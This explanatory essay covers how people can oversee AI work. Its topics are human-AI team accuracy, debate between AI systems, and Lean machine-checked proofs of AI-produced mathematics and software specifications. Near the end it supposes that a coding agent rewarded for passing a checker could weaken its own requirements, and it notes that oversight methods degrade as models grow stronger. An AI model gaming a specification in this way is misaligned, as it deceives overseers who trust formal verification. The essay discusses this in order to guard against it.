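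Other forms of help have been less successful. According to Jain's summary, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams were more likely to gain when the person was already better than the AI, or when the AI did only part of the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that their clearer interface for reviewing agents raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

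These results suggest that help raises accuracy when it gives people something they can check, such as a quotation or a disputed fact. When it gives them a conclusion, they become more accurate where the AI is right and less accurate where it is wrong. A developer who chooses between assistants by users' overall accuracy could easily pick one that makes users worse at catching errors.

But help can raise accuracy without offsetting the effect of complexity. Suppose unaided reviewers get 80% of simple cases right and 60% of complex ones. An assistant that raises these figures to 85% and 65% is useful, but the gap is still 20 points. One that raises them to 82% and 78% narrows the gap to 4 points. None of these experiments compares simple and complex versions of the same task both with and without help, so we can't use them to tell the two kinds of assistant apart.

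The nearest evidence, from games between AI systems, is not encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. People may respond differently from AI judges, as they did in Carro's experiment. Until someone tests this, developers have good reason to prefer work whose correctness doesn't depend on a person's judgement, such as a proof that a computer can check.

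## Mathematical proofs written by AI and checked by computer

In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest…* (2026). The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, which would take a person 7,500 hours to read at ten seconds each, or almost five years of full-time work. Nobody had to read them to check the proof, because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The checker mechanically verifies every step of a formally written proof without a human judge, whereas in a debate between AI systems a person still has to judge the last disputed claim.

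### Definition, statement and proof

This short Lean file proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines *n* as even if some whole number *k* makes *n* = 2*k*. The next two lines, up to the first `:=`, state that if *a* and *b* are even, so is *a* + *b*. The rest is the proof. It takes the numbers *k* and *m* for which *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, and gives *k* + *m* as the number whose double is *a* + *b*. `omega`, a tool that comes with Lean, does the arithmetic.

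Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against fixed logical rules. Tools like `omega` are complicated and may have bugs, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so their bugs normally cause a proof to fail rather than a false theorem to be accepted. The kernel can have bugs too. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one that affected the soundness of Lean's checks. People can guard against such bugs by exporting a proof and checking it independently, as *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) points out. A false proof would then have to get past two separately written programs.

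Authors can also leave gaps openly, either by assuming an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or by writing `sorry` in place of a missing proof. *Axioms*, part of Lean's official manual, explains that Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* says that checking a proof's axioms also reveals any `sorry`.

A person must still read the definition and the statement. If the author forgot the 2 and wrote *n* = *k*, every number would count as "even", and Lean would accept the theorem with the same proof. The check would be just as reliable, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers.

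### Which mistakes the checker exposes

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but allows zero. This version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it could pass and the author would soon discover the mistake. Authors often discover that a statement is too strong when they fail to prove it. An error that makes a statement too weak only makes the proof easier, so a reader should look hardest for missing requirements, or conditions that nothing can meet.

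The statement a computer has checked is often weaker than the reader expects. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but anyone who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

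OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a milder case. Szeider read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, but with a weaker limit on running time than the paper's. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

### How much is left to read

Xena gives figures for three well-known statements. The reading times assume 400 lines an hour, the rate used earlier for a developer reviewing an agent's code:

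| Statement | Lean code behind it | What a person must read | Reading time, all code → essential part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | A line or two | 20 years → minutes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Over 250,000 lines | About 5,600 lines | 625 hours → 14 hours |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines | Up to all of it | 25 hours → up to 25 hours |

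The statement of Fermat's theorem is so short because the definitions it uses are already in Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked. Once people have checked a definition there, every later theorem can reuse it. The other two statements need many definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet.

The AI company Axiom has formalised the proof of the classification, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked the formalisation's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That evidence covers only one kind of error. If a definition had left out a real group, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed, but if a definition were loose enough to admit an extra group, the theorem would be weaker and the proof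 would still pass. Someone still has to do the fourteen hours of reading, which is a manageable amount.

The length of the proof hardly matters. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about two similar calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450 for the grid with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. Written out in full, either calculation on a 20-by-20 grid has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The determinant has a shortcut, but the theorem shows that, for ordinary numbers, additions and multiplications alone give no comparable shortcut for the permanent.

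Anthropic's formal proof has 73,000 lines and OpenAI's has 440,000, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). A person who misjudged one line in 10,000 would make about seven mistakes in the first and 44 in the second. The accuracy of Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, doesn't fall with length, so the longer proof is just as trustworthy. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, so there are about 1,000 lines of Lean per page. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) had suggested that a high ratio like this might be why few theorems in the field had formal proofs, but the ratio matters much less when AI writes them.

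Mathematicians could also test the definitions by trying to prove in Lean that the companies' separate formalisations of "VP" and "VNP" are equivalent. If one version had left out a requirement, the attempt should fail. Comparing only the two final theorems would not test the definitions, because any two proved statements trivially imply each other.

### A fluid with or without a push

The Navier–Stokes results show how much can depend on one term. The equations describe how a fluid's velocity *u* changes:

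∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = ν∇²*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

Here *p* is pressure, ν measures how thick the fluid is, and *f* is an outside force, such as stirring. A further condition keeps the fluid's volume constant. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's September proof shows that it can, for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that a flow can blow up with no outside force.

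The November theorem implies the September one, because a force of zero is also a smooth force, but the reverse does not hold. The official description of the prize problem allows an outside force, so OpenAI answered the question as set. Only the second proof showed that a fluid can break down without an outside force. The kernel checks both theorems in the same way, so people have to decide which question matters to them.

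Neither theorem matters much for practical forecasting. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that an answer in either direction would not radically change how people model weather or climate. Szeider showed from the parameters in the paper that OpenAI's new algorithm for 3-SAT is no practical help either. Readers would not have learned this from the verified statement alone.

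### What understanding adds to certainty

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, mathematicians don't know that a theorem is true until they have studied the proof and convinced themselves. That is a very high standard, but he is right that a reader who accepts a Lean result is relying on authority. Lean is an unusually good authority because others can repeat its calculation, whereas investors who relied on an AAA grade were trusting a forecast. Repeating the calculation can require powerful hardware. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check the Fermat proof and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

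In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which lets people see why a result is true. The two used to come together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without grasping its main ideas. They argue that OpenAI produced an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a real solution. That is too strict, since OpenAI's agents did settle the question with a proof. But they are right that people can do more with an idea than with a certificate that a result is true. They also acknowledge that a great idea with an incomplete proof can block progress, because others can't safely build on it.

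The idea behind a proof can be far shorter than the proof itself. Before the November results, Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved blowup for several related equations with an outside force, building on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone. The method adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, lets the slower motion amplify them until they dominate, and then repeats with even finer ripples. Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent weeks getting arguments with a lot of AI input into an acceptable form.

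Tao later ranked three November results by how well people had "digested" them, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

| Result | What people had to read |
|---|---|
| Blowup for the Euler equations (fluids without friction), no outside force | A human-readable proof |
| Blowup for Navier–Stokes, no outside force | A technically readable paper with a broadly clear strategy |
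| Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, about patterns in prime numbers | An enormous proof in Lean only |

The Navier–Stokes strategy is to compute an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. For the Riemann proof, mathematicians first tried to work out the strategy from the code.

Researchers were quicker to make sense of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's refutation on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens (pieces of words) with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation of Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The site that hosts the paper still labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported that other researchers had posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's announcement.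 Formal checking makes simplifying proofs safer, because anyone who shortens a proof can have a computer check the new version.

Tao had worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. The problem was valuable largely because attempts to solve it might produce new methods, and people have less reason to look for them once the answer is known. The quick simplifications are encouraging, but they don't show that anyone will put the same effort into less famous results.

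### From theorems to software

Leonardo de Moura began Lean in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to Computational Complexity. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that people have used such tools to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, although even experts found writing the proofs slow and error-prone. AI is removing much of that difficulty. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the Fermat proof in 11 days, largely on its own.

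For software, the statement is a specification of what the program must do. Even a simple specification can be wrong. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Wi-Fi security had a more serious gap. Under the WPA2 standard, a device and a network exchange four messages to set up an encryption key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that outsiders can't forge the messages. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker could still decrypt some traffic by replaying the third message. This made the device install the same key again and reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key. The earlier proof was correct, but it didn't cover whether devices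 install each key only once.

A specification can also cover a control system but leave out the equipment it controls. At Three Mile Island, the control system sent the signal to close a relief valve, but the valve stuck open. A proof that the system sent the signal would have been correct. To prove that the valve would close, engineers would have had to assume that it would respond to the signal, but it did not.

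Other tasks have no adequate formal statement. A computer could prove that Jayanne 4's formula never pays less than €115 per €100 invested, but not that the fund suits a particular saver. Nobody can define a school bus in terms of a camera's pixels precisely enough to prove that a car will always recognise one. Nobody can define a fair summary or a wise plan precisely enough for a proof either.

Most software falls in between. For the web shop's password reset, a developer could require that each link works only once, expires after an hour, and goes only to the address on the account. Someone other than the coding agent should write or approve these requirements, because an agent rewarded for passing the checker could otherwise gain by weakening them. Existing tools can check that a finished proof establishes the statement fixed in advance and uses only approved axioms. The developer would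 then check three requirements instead of 600 lines of code, though only for the properties those requirements cover. A person would still have to judge whether customers can understand the email.
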